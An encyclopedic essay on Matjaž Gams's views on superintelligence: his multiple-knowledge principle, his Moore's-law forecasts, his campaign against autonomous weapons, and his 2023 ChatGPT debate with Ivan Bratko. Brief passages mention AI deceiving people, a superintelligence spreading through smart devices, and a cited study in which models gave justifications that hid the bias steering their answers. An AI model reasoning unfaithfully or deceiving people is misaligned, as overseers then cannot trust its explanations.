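# Matjaž Gams on superintelligence and the technological singularity

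## The principle of multiple knowledge, 1989 to 2001

Matjaž Gams is a Slovenian computer scientist at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana. He works on machine learning and intelligent systems, and since at least 2017 he has also spoken and written about superintelligence and how it would affect humanity. He received his doctorate from the University of Ljubljana in 1989 for work on the use of multiple models in machine learning. He led the institute's Department of Intelligent Systems for two decades, until June 2024 according to *Mar še ni povedal dovolj?*, an article in the Slovenian weekly Mladina (31 July 2026), though some biographies still call him its head. He still works in the department, which Mitja Luštrek now leads. From 2017 to 2022 he also represented science in the National Council, the upper chamber of Slovenia's parliament.

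Four terms recur in Gams's public statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving AI drives technological growth that people can no longer predict or control. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

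Gams took an early interest in the fate of humanity. Gams (2020), in *Personal bibliography for the period 1973-2004*, lists a 1985 magazine article whose Slovenian title translates as "Computing and artificial reason: the flourishing or ruin of humanity". In his research papers of the 1990s, he asked the more basic question of why computers were not intelligent at all. His answer was the principle of multiple knowledge, which he used again from 2024 on to explain superintelligence.

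### Several models instead of one

The principle began as practical advice about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Gams and Križman (1991), in *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge*, observed that such programs succeeded only on small, well-understood problems where the specialists agreed. For harder problems, no single compact body of knowledge exists. People handle these by forming expert groups and checking one another's results, but computer programs of the time nearly always relied on one procedure. Gams and Križman therefore proposed building several knowledge bases for the same problem and using them together. They claimed that this generally works better than using one, as long as the knowledge bases "reasonably cooperate". They left the hard part, finding a reasonable combination, to the user.

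Machine-learning researchers now use the term "ensemble" for such a set of models, whose answers a program combines into one. An example, which is not Gams's own, shows why an ensemble can help. Three programs answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%), so the group is right 89.6% of the time. If each program is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 35.2%. If all three make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than any one of them.

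Gams and Križman first tested the idea on simulated classifiers. Each run had 10,000 tasks, and each method was right half the time, independently of the others. A plain vote among such methods gains nothing, so each answer also had a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the published example, the simulation set this score above one half for right answers and below it for wrong ones in 10% of cases, and otherwise chose it at random. Always taking the most confident method's answer raised accuracy from 50.1% with one method to 53.6% with three and 54.5% with five, but only to 55.7% with 30. Accuracy levelled off because answers with high confidence were right 55% of the time, so adding more methods could not raise it further, apart from chance variation. After more than 2,000 such runs with other settings, Gams and Križman concluded that combining methods helps when confidence goes with correctness,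 when no method is much worse than the best, and when the methods are not too similar.

On real data the gains were small. Over three years the researchers ran around 20 AI and statistical systems on two sets of medical records, 150 from lymphography and 339 of primary tumours, with diagnoses that came mainly from autopsies. They combined the best two methods, one from each tradition, in a system called GINESYS, which came first in all but 3 of 164 averages, each taken over ten tests. Its lead over the runner-up was typically about 1%, against a spread of about 5% between tests. Gams and Križman acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but put more weight on how regularly it appeared. That regularity is suggestive, but the 164 averages are not independent evidence because the tests reshuffled the same patients.

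They also saw benefits beyond accuracy. In a textbook exercise, a program must learn what an arch is from two arches and two near misses. FOIL, a well-known learning program by Ross Quinlan, returned the single rule that one upright supports the top block and the two uprights do not touch. That rule also accepts a structure whose second upright supports nothing. GINESYS found two equally good rules, one for each upright, which showed that the four examples were not enough to determine what an arch is.

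This modest version of the principle has held up well. Gams and Križman could already cite Wray Buntine, who in 1989 had raised accuracy by growing ten different decision trees for one problem. Ensembles have since become routine in machine learning.

### Weak AI and the strong thesis

Two years later Gams turned from accuracy to intelligence, where multiple knowledge was at first only one of several ideas. In *Real AI*, Gams (1993) wrote that no program yet deserved to be called intelligent. Neural networks of the day seemed to him little more than numeric filters. Chess programs had shown that methods without intelligence could perform a task people thought required it. A machine passes the Turing test if a human judge conversing in text cannot tell it from a person. Gams pointed out that a program playing superb chess would fail if it could not explain its moves, while a human novice would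 pass.

Gams thought machines lacked intelligence, which for him "first of all means getting better over time", because hardly any AI program of 1993 learned from its mistakes. He attributed this to the fact that nobody knew how to represent different kinds of knowledge and combine them in one system. Without that, he thought, machines probably could not learn successfully from their environment. He also allowed that intelligence might emerge in successful information-processing machines or beings with no deeper principle behind it.

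In *Strong vs. Weak AI*, Gams (1995) divided the principle of multiple knowledge into two theses. The "general" thesis repeats the advice of 1991 that on real-life problems, several models representing different viewpoints usually do better than one, if someone can design a reasonable way to combine them. The "strong" thesis is that multiple models are "an integral and necessary part of intelligence in any machine or being". Gams considered them necessary but not sufficient, so a system with only one model could not be intelligent, however fast it was.

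Confusingly, the strong thesis belongs to what Gams called weak AI. He borrowed the terms from the philosopher John Searle and altered them. For him, strong AI is the claim that purely algorithmic processes can produce intelligence regardless of technology or architecture. Weak AI is the research programme of those who reject this claim and look to neuroscience, philosophy and physics for what is missing. The "weak intelligence" of his later book title refers to this programme, not to feeble intelligence or to the narrow, single-task systems that people often call weak AI today.

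Gams's main evidence against strong AI came from two giant projects, neither of which had produced an intelligent machine. Japan's Fifth Generation project had built computers around logic programming. CYC, which Doug Lenat began in the United States in 1984, had stored about a million statements of common-sense and other general knowledge by 1995. Gams thought neither project could have succeeded, because each took a one-sided approach. In his view, an intelligent system would need multiple knowledge together with intentionality (thoughts that are about something), consciousness, autonomy, generality and adaptability. He estimated that over 99% of existing computer systems relied on a single model.

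In *A Debate on Strong AI critically examined*, Marciszewski (1998) criticized a companion article by Gams for inferring a general law from failed projects. The Fifth Generation project failed with one historical form of logic, he argued, which does not imply that a different logic, such as one at work in the brain, would fail too. Although his criticism did not address multiple knowledge, it also applies there, since the failure of some single-model systems does not show that all of them must fail.

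The 1995 article contains less evidence that intelligence *requires* multiplicity than its list of confirmations suggests. Several items concern only performance, and these support the general thesis. Gams cited results in learning theory by which a combined system does at least as well as its best member, and his own calculations that the rule for combining need be right only about 60% of the time to bring an improvement. The rest are mostly analogies with people. Expert groups outperform single experts, the brain has two halves that can work separately, and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman held that groups of neurons compete with one another. Gams also hypothesized that humans owe their success to the rise of multiplicity in their brains. All this, if correct, describes how one intelligent species works and leaves open whether another design could work as well. He also offered a speculative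 "possible theoretical background" in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which many universes exist side by side, and later gave it a chapter of his book.

Gams also argued that intelligent systems are very rare among all possible systems, so researchers are unlikely to find one unless they first assume the right special properties. This is sensible advice to researchers about where to search, but it cannot show that multiplicity is one of those properties.

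### The paradox

In 2001 Gams gathered these ideas in a book, *Weak Intelligence: Through the Principle and Paradox of Multiple Knowledge*. His web page for the book, *Weak intelligence*, lists a section on the paradox but does not state it, and neither does his longer online summary, *Weak Intelligence*, from about the same time. However, the 1995 article contains a puzzle that fits the name and is probably the paradox he meant.

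Anyone can turn a set of models into one model. Writing the rules of the illustration's three voting programs one after another and adding the vote produces a single program that is right 89.6% of the time. So a single model can be that accurate, but according to Gams, a learner that builds only one model can practically never reach that accuracy. It must build several and merge them afterwards. He argues that every model imposes its own structure on the data and fits the noise along with the pattern, and that during construction it is hard to tell which structure will suit unseen cases. Once several models exist, discarding the unsuccessful parts is usually not too difficult. In his own experiments, the merged model was even simpler and more accurate than the set it came from.

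This is plausible as an account of learning, but it creates a problem for the strong thesis. If every multiple system has a single-model equivalent, the thesis needs an independent way to count models. Gams said that a single-model computer system capable of truly intelligent behaviour would prove him wrong, but that an intelligent program on an ordinary computer would not be enough. However, a defender of the thesis could find several models inside any intelligent program. The same problem arises with language models. *Primerjava lastnosti človeške kognicije in umetne inteligence* (Jamšek, Smodiš and colleagues, including Gams, 2025) found that they have great multiplicity of knowledge, but that their way of computing is still not multiple enough for true intelligence.

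### Interaction and the Turing machine

By the time of the book, Gams had shifted his emphasis from combining models to their interaction. He argued that neurons exchange signals as simple as those of a switch and that the human genome turned out to hold surprisingly few genes, so the power must lie in how the parts interact. In his view, thinking arises from the way mental processes interact with each other and with the environment, rather than from special properties of brain tissue, which was the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal. Gams called this view an assumption. The success of the methods simulated in 1991 is not evidence about interaction, because those methods guessed separately and a fixed rule combined their guesses.

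It also put Gams at odds with a foundation of computer science, the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. In 1995 Gams had thought that either an ordinary computer might simulate intelligence, if its program were multiple enough and had the other necessary properties, or intelligence might need a more powerful kind of machine. In the later summary he favoured the second possibility, writing that humans are slower than computers but "in principle stronger computing mechanisms".

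One of the two objections Gams reported from conference audiences was that a Turing machine with many tapes can do nothing that a machine with one tape cannot. He replied that the difference lies in multiple programs interacting, and he cited the computer scientist Peter Wegner, who held that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. The reply falls short because one ordinary computer can imitate any number of programs that interact only with each other. The classical model does leave out unforeseeable input from the outside world, but a single program can receive such input as easily as several can. Wegner's argument, if it works, therefore supports openness to outside input rather than the use of multiple programs.

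Other listeners were unimpressed, saying that everybody knows several heads are better than one, and asked what followed from it. Gams answered with a list of consequences. Computing textbooks would need a new chapter, and designers would have to build machines "in the multiple way". Each person would turn out to be a society of minds, a phrase he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Finally, he said that people may travel through a huge number of possible universes, a claim that the classification experiments do not come close to supporting.

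Although Gams criticized computers, he wrote that science would very probably make it possible to build intelligent machines "sooner or later", but on a different design. He did not believe that speed alone would bring them, citing what he called the empirical argument, which he credited to Searle, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes. According to this argument, computers double their performance about every two years, so if they had been even slightly intelligent ten years earlier, their intelligence should have been obvious by the time he wrote. Five doublings in ten years multiply performance by 32, so the argument has some force, but only if intelligence grows in step with computing power. An ability that appears only above a certain scale could stay invisible through many doublings and then emerge quickly.

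## Forecasting from Moore's law, 2002 to 2022

In his 2001 book, Gams cited the steady doubling of computer performance as evidence that computers were not intelligent. Over the next two decades, he increasingly cited it as a reason to expect rapid progress in AI. The best-known version of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gams first presented a collection of such regularities in 2002 and later taught them as information society laws.

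At that rate, the number of transistors grows 32-fold in ten years and 1,024-fold in twenty. Forecasting AI from this growth also requires assuming that more transistors mean more computing power and that more computing power means more intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Gams still had reasons to doubt the second assumption.

### Stronger than a Turing machine

Gams marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with a lecture in Maribor on 17 May 2012, published in Slovenian as *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja* (2012). He showed a graph on which computing power rises steadily while human ability stays level. He said it was wrong to forecast from these two lines that computers will soon overtake people, because such forecasts leave out tools. A third line, for people who use computers, runs above the other two, but only as long as people add something that the computers lack. Gams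 also expected that once computers became truly intelligent, their development would accelerate enormously and speed up human development too. This resembles the technological singularity, but he gave no date for it.

He still doubted that ordinary computers would get that far. In the lecture and in *Alan Turing, Turing Machines and Stronger* (2013), he discussed hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that could solve problems no Turing machine can. His own candidate, the Multiple Turing Machine, applies the principle of multiple knowledge. It consists of two Turing machines that rewrite each other's programs while receiving information from the outside world. As in his earlier argument from interaction, any extra power would have to come from the outside information.

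Gams used the halting problem to argue that "humans are computationally stronger than computers". The problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do this in every case. Gams cited authors who claim that people can. But people have only ever solved particular cases, as computers also do. Someone who could solve every case could settle many open mathematical conjectures by checking whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops. Gams had conceded part of the difficulty in his 2012 lecture, saying that nobody could find a task that people can do and a Turing machine in principle cannot. The logician Martin Davis had already rejected the whole idea in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004).

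He also updated his empirical argument in 2013. By his count, computer performance had improved 100,000-fold in twenty years, or more than 16 doublings, yet interrogators in the Turing test needed no more questions than before to tell computers from people. If minds were a stronger kind of machine than Turing machines, Moore's law could never close the gap, because it only makes Turing machines faster.

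### The keynote and the special issue of 2017

Gams began treating superintelligence as a separate subject in 2017. His teaching page, *Inteligentni sistemi and robotika*, lists lectures on it for the academic years 2016–17 to 2018–19. The lecture on 20 April 2017 drew 120 listeners. A month later, nine people came to a session on his regular subjects.

In the same year he gave a keynote, "Superintelligence and future of human civilization", at the ICT Innovations conference. In the three-sentence abstract, he based his predictions on "basic information laws such as Moore's law", which he expected to hold for decades. He also mentioned dangers, so that people could avoid them. The abstract gives no date for superintelligence.

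Gams was also editor-in-chief of Informatica, a Slovenian computing journal, which published a special issue on superintelligence in 2017. He wrote in his *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017) that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had helped him find Roman Yampolskiy. He considered Yampolskiy's book *Artificial Superintelligence* more technical than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and credited Yampolskiy with "a major boost" to the issue. Three more guest editors joined in the following weeks: Nell Watson, an engineer and futurist; Matthijs Maas, a doctoral researcher on law and global catastrophic threats; and Ryan Carey, a research intern in AI safety.

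To show how fast AI was growing, Gams reported that submissions to IJCAI, a leading AI conference, had risen from 2,294 in 2016 to 2,540 in 2017. China supplied 37% of them, and the European Union and the United States 18% each. The 11% annual increase is much slower than Moore's law, and submissions measure research activity rather than machine ability. His examples of machine ability were better evidence of progress. Neural networks had matched people on some visual tests around 2015 and then surpassed them, and programs had beaten the best players of poker and the video game Dota 2, though only in two-player versions.

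Even so, Gams concluded that AI "stubbornly lacks general intelligence" and consciousness. He called the Turing test "mission impossible" for even the most advanced systems and cited his 2001 book for the claim that current computers do the wrong kind of computing. He wrote that perhaps people need not worry so much about a superintelligence that surpasses them in every category. He stressed the danger of misuse, since people can use any major power to do harm. But he considered rapid progress in AI necessary to prevent the decline or self-destruction of civilization.

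### Twenty-four laws

Gams and Tine Kolenik (2021) gave the fullest account of the laws four years later, in *Relations between Electronics, Artificial Intelligence and Information Society through Information Society Rules*. Of their 24 laws, 15 concern hardware and communications. Some describe exponential growth, such as Joy's law, that peak computer speed doubles every year. Others describe costs or limits. Rock's law is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Amdahl's law is that the speedup from extra processors is limited by how much of a task can run in parallel. If 95% of the work can, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times.

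The remaining nine deal with software, the economy and society. One of them, "Gams' law", is about money, not intelligence. Gams explains it with the example of an island whose people trade pigs and coconuts. The king introduces paper notes worth one pig each, and the island appears twice as rich to anyone who counts both the notes and the pigs. A successor does the same with a digital currency. The islanders still have the same number of pigs, but the elite that issues the money can buy more goods from neighbouring islands.

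Gams and Kolenik acknowledged that several laws were already failing; disk capacity, for example, had levelled off around 2019. They explained that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, exponential growth and then saturation, but that engineers had so far always found a successor. Gams recalled that a professor had warned him 40 years earlier that progress was slowing down. He and Kolenik expected similar progress for another "decade or two", and in an interview with Kapitanovič (2023) Gams maintained that Moore's law still held. Past replacements support a forecast for the near future, but they don't show when engineers will stop finding successors.

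### From computing power to intelligence

In their 2021 paper, Gams and Kolenik concluded that the growth of computing power "basically guaranteed" that AI would solve harder problems in time. They called past pessimism about AI ill-founded, because it was only a matter of time before better electronics brought progress. This is hard to reconcile with Gams's articles of 2012 and 2013, in which he held that people do a kind of computing that faster chips could not supply. The 2021 paper does not mention that objection.

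The broad expectation has proved right, since AI systems trained with far more computing power have solved much harder problems. However, the extrapolation has several weaknesses as a forecasting method. One is that the result depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. Over twenty years, a doubling every two years gives growth of about 1,000 times, while the 50% annual gain in chip capacity that Gams and Kolenik also cite gives 3,300 times, and Joy's law gives a million. Another weakness is that computing power may not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. Pollack's law, which they also cite, holds that a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its complexity, so 1,024 times the complexity yields 32 times the performance. Many processors working together can do better, within the limits of Amdahl's law.

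Moore's law also explains only a small part of the growth in computing power used by AI developers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in the years after 2012. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase. Most of the growth must therefore have come from other sources, such as using more chips for longer, and Moore's law cannot be used to predict how long developers will keep paying for that.

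Exponential growth alone does not give a date for superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected growth of hardware, and treated creating the software as a separate problem. On that basis he made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Gams and Kolenik asked when AI would outperform people in nearly everything but gave no date, and they noted that new methods arrive in bursts. Exponential growth can also be slow. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest.

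### Autonomous weapons

In these years Gams campaigned against a more immediate danger, autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In October 2015 the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society, SLAIS (2015), announced that it had joined an international initiative against them. Together with three other Slovenian societies, it had held a panel discussion and written to the prime minister. In his 2017 editorial, Gams argued for a ban because autonomous weapons would probably make war even more inhumane, and because banning them was one of the preconditions for keeping superintelligence from turning malignant. He also quoted the warning in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) that such weapons would allow war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

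On 21 November 2018 he spoke for SLAIS at the United Nations in Geneva, at a lunchtime side event of the annual meeting on conventional weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced the event as *European views on the call to ban killer robots* (2018). The annual meeting ended two days later with an agreement to keep talking, but without a clear objective. In *Handful of Countries* (2018), the campaign blamed a few states, including the United States and Russia. In February 2026 it was still asking for binding laws, and it criticized a summit on military AI for offering only guidelines (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

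Gams made his strongest claim in *Stop autonomous weapons*, a letter to Mary Wareham, who was stepping down as the campaign's coordinator. He counted autonomous weapons among the ten existential dangers and added that without them, the danger from AI seemed minuscule. He gave no argument for this. An AI system could do great harm without weapons of its own, for instance by attacking computer networks or deceiving people. In 2021 Gams and Kolenik themselves suggested that a superintelligence could spread easily through smart devices, homes and cities. The letter is undated, but Gams probably wrote it in late 2020 or 2021, since he mentions three conference papers on the longevity of civilization.

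### How long civilization will last

The letter also contains a forecast for humanity as a whole, that civilization will most likely last from 1,000 to 10,000 years. The Slovenian Academy of Engineering's profile *Matjaž Gams* adds the condition "unless we expand to other planets". The estimate comes from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to calculate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy:

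N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

L is the average time a civilization remains detectable. Šircelj, Guzelj Blatnik and colleagues, including Gams, rearranged the equation in *Expected human longevity* (2019) to calculate L from the other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| N | Detectable civilizations in the galaxy now | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 |
| R | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
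| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets with life | A distribution from earlier research |
| fi | Share of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |

Suppose, for example, that ten stars form each year, half of them have planets, and those stars have an average of 0.5 habitable planets each. Life arises on half of the habitable planets, intelligence arises on 1% of the planets with life, and 10% of the intelligent civilizations become detectable. A new detectable civilization then appears every 800 years on average. For one to exist at any given time, each must last an average of 800 years, and for ten to exist, each must last an average of 8,000. The researchers drew many such sets of values at random for each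 value of N.

The estimated lifetime depends almost entirely on N, with a median of 2,200 years for N = 1, 220,000 years for N = 100 and 22 million years for N = 10,000. Šircelj and colleagues took 10,000 as the upper limit because astronomers have detected no signals. They assumed that signals are detectable from 1,000 light years away and that the galaxy's radius is 100,000 light years, so that searches cover one ten-thousandth of its disc. But 100,000 light years is closer to the galaxy's diameter. Halving the radius lowers the limit to 2,500 civilizations, which still allows a median lifetime of 5.5 million years. The lack of detected signals therefore does not imply a short life for humanity, since civilizations may simply be rare.

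The researchers based their figure of about 10,000 years partly on the point after which the probability curve falls by less than 1% per century. For N = 100, that point is 9,300 years, although half of the simulated lifetimes exceed 220,000 years. A civilization may also become undetectable without dying out. Gams had mentioned this possibility in his 2012 lecture, crediting Drake with the idea that advanced civilizations switch to other means of communication.

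In his letter, Gams called the results "conclusive" and put the chance of lasting even a million years close to zero. Marinko, Žaucer and colleagues, a group that included Gams, soon gave reason to doubt this. In *Sensitivity of expected civilization longevity models* (2021), they found that the outcome depends strongly on the assumed shape of the distributions. When they assumed that planets like Earth are very rare, the most likely lifetime was around a million years. They thought that observations of other planetary systems did not support this assumption well, but left the choice between the models to future observations.

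The calculation does not include AI, so the estimate would be the same if superintelligence were harmless or impossible. Šircelj and colleagues wrote that AI would probably lead to superintelligence and that a conflict with it could annihilate civilization, but they said so in a list of possible causes of extinction that also includes nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. The equation includes none of these causes, nor does it include settling other planets.

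## The dispute with Ivan Bratko over ChatGPT, 2023

Up to 2022, Gams forecast rapid progress in AI without saying what kind of program would lead to superintelligence. In 2023 his candidate was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. On 25 March 2023 the Slovenian newspaper Delo printed a joint interview with Gams and Ivan Bratko. The journalist, Pija Kapitanovič, asked whether ChatGPT could lead to superintelligence. Gams said that the trend would lead there, and Bratko called this nonsense. All quotations from the interview are translated from Slovenian.

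Bratko had supervised Gams's doctorate and led the Department of Intelligent Systems until 2002; Gams later succeeded him. Bratko is best known for a textbook on AI programming in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical facts and rules. That work belongs to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as statements a program can reason with, whereas language models store what they have learned as billions of numbers.

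### A learning child or a splendid façade

Both men thought ChatGPT was useful. Bratko admitted that five years earlier he would not have expected such progress, and he called ChatGPT by far the best program for generating Slovenian text. Gams had told his students and colleagues to use it for all their writing and programming. He said he could draft a scientific text in plain language and the program would put it into scientific style in two seconds, which would have taken him at least a few hours.

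They disagreed about what lay behind the fluent text. Bratko considered ChatGPT "a splendid façade" with no real content behind it, because it had no explicit representation of what a text means. He thought this left it with practically no chance of correct logical reasoning. The lack does no harm in fiction, where readers supply the meaning themselves, but he found that ChatGPT failed in physics. When he and his students tried quite a few problems, it made worse mistakes than primary-school pupils, such as giving the answer that the water in a vessel could stand higher than the rim. Bratko inferred that language models would also be bad at programming, and he considered it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT to develop larger useful systems by itself.

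Gams replied that critics should wait a few years. He said that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eleven days earlier, could already think "twice as well", but did not say how he had measured this. He agreed that ChatGPT was not a superintelligence, but thought it would go down in history as a milestone, like the first computer victory over a human at chess. He also called it a child that was still learning. Bratko answered that such a child had little chance of learning anything great.

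The comparison with a child is misleading in one respect. Gams said these programs learn from day to day, but the network behind a chatbot normally stays fixed while people use it, and improves when the company trains a new version. This difference matters by the standard Gams set in 1993, when he made improvement over time the first mark of intelligence.

They also disagreed about what further progress would require. Bratko thought ChatGPT had reached the point where more data would certainly not help much. He said it lacked a treatment of meaning. AI researchers already had formal languages for expressing meaning and algorithms for reasoning with them, he argued, but language models used neither. He favoured neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit representations of knowledge, although he conceded that it had not yet produced a breakthrough. Gams pointed to the speed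 of development, which he called phenomenal. He said the programs take in practically the whole web and then answer from their own "model of the world".

Bratko's proposal is closer to Gams's principle of multiple knowledge than Gams's own answer is. A neuro-symbolic system combines two very different methods, whereas a language model appears to be a single network. Gams did not mention the principle in the interview and based his forecast on how fast the programs were improving.

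### How Bratko's objections have fared

Bratko's prediction about programming has proved the least accurate. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problems from software projects, such as bugs to fix. The best model tested, Claude 2 from the AI company Anthropic, solved 2% of them. Two years later, Anthropic (2025) reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that its newer model had solved 80.9% of a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. The gain does not come from the model alone, because the newer model could search the project's files and run commands, which Claude 2 could not do in its test. Fixing a bug is also a smaller task than developing a large system unaided. Gams was more accurate when he said that everyone could now "program" by describing what they wanted, as they would to a human assistant.

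AI systems have also overcome the supposed barrier to logical reasoning. Google DeepMind (2024) reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school pupils. AlphaProof wrote its proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones.

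In physics, too, the models have improved greatly. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) compiled difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology for *GPQA*. Experts in each field answered 65% correctly, and the best system based on GPT-4 answered 39%. OpenAI (2024) reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that its model o1 had outscored experts with doctorates on a selected set of these questions. Such scores do not rule out elementary mistakes like the one about the water level.

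Whether the models represent meaning is harder to test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's choice of legal moves changed to match. So a network that only learns to continue sequences can build a usable model of what the sequences describe, at least in a simple game. This supports Gams's remark about a model of the world, but the representation is implicit, and Bratko had asked for an explicit one.

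Bratko had also cited two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila. Two years earlier, he said, both had answered that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, "doesn't know what it's talking about". Bengio soon became much less sure of the technology's limits. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had previously thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

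Gams came close to Bratko's view of understanding later that year. *ChatGPT through Tononi's Definition of Consciousness*, his paper in *Zbornik 26. mednarodne multikonference Informacijska družba* (2023), the proceedings of a conference held in Ljubljana in October, says that ChatGPT can imitate human thinking but is "devoid of genuine understanding". If he held both views, he must have thought either that development could reach superintelligence from programs that do not understand or that understanding would come later, but he did not say which.

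Three years later Bratko proposed a test of understanding that does not depend on how a program works inside. At a round table at the Jožef Stefan Institute, reported in Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026), he said that people can judge a machine's understanding by its answers and behaviour, much as they judge one another's. For controlling AI, he cares most that a system responds as one would expect from someone who understands the task. The article does not report him saying that current models pass this test. He also wanted AI systems to be able to justify their answers, so that people can judge the arguments as they would those of a fallible expert. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models towards wrong answers,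 for example by making "A" the correct option in every sample question. The models then justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

### More data or a missing component

Bratko's claim about data was too pessimistic. Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) compares two of the company's language models of nearly the same size. The older one was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 45.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing yields 25%. The newer one was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and scored 66.6%. Meta had also selected the newer data more carefully, so the larger quantity does not explain the whole gain.

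His claim that something was missing was better supported. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a finished language model further on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding it for correct ones. The model learned to reason at greater length before answering, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although the network was no larger and had read no additional web text. Scale alone would not explain such gains, which came from training for reasoning. Scale still mattered, because the method needs a capable model to start from and a great deal of computing power.

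Tools supplied another part of what was missing, as models now run code, search the web and submit proofs to checkers such as Lean, a product of the symbolic tradition. The clearest success for the combination Bratko favoured was AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Its symbolic engine deduced what it could from a diagram, and a language model suggested an extra point or line when the engine got stuck. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the two together solved 25. But in 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad working entirely in natural language. An explicit symbolic component can therefore help a great deal, but it has not proved necessary for reasoning at that level.

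Gams's forecast that "the trend" would continue has held up better than Bratko's doubts, partly because it was so broad. Gams did not say whether he expected the gains to come from data, new training methods or tools, so almost any improvement would have confirmed it. Superintelligence would have to exceed people in nearly every domain, but at the same round table in 2026 the computer scientist Marko Robnik Šikonja said AI's abilities were still very uneven, strong where the rules are clear, as in mathematics, and much less certain where a question requires understanding social relations.

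### Tools and human intelligence

Gams put at least as much weight on what ChatGPT would do for its users. He said in the interview that people could write texts several times faster and better with such programs. He was more moderate a year later in the slides for his lecture *Kako z GPT doseči dvakratno povečanje produktivnosti?* (2024), where he wrote that GPT could double productivity "fairly easily". *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time for short writing tasks by 40%, making people about 1.7 times as fast, and also improved quality. This is close to Gams's later figure, though only for tasks that suit the program.

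He also hoped that ChatGPT would raise human intelligence. He argued that people had been stagnating mentally for lack of a new tool, and that the last big jump in average intelligence had come with mobile phones. Evidence from Norway makes that jump unlikely. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The later cohorts took the test while mobile phones were spreading, though this does not mean that phones caused the decline.

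### Weapons, false information and labels

When Kapitanovič asked whether people should fear AI, Bratko recalled a dinner in 2013 with Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Russell had told him that AI was suddenly no longer fun, "as if we had invented the atomic bomb", and that it was time to ask what to do with it. Gams was calmer. He said that experts knew what they must not do and hardly disagreed about it, and gave the example of autonomous weapons, which he had already campaigned against. He saw the problem as politicians, who often decided otherwise. He expected computing to keep developing exponentially for decades but did not treat that speed as a danger. Three and a half years later, it is too early to judge his forecast.

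Bratko's more immediate worry was "information pollution". He said clumsy writing had often given online fraud away, and flawless machine-written messages would remove that clue. Such messages could also be used for political manipulation, each tailored to its target. Official statistics quoted by Primorske novice show that by early 2026, 72% of people in Slovenia had come across false or doubtful content online within three months. AI did not produce all of this content, and the figure does not show how much it added.

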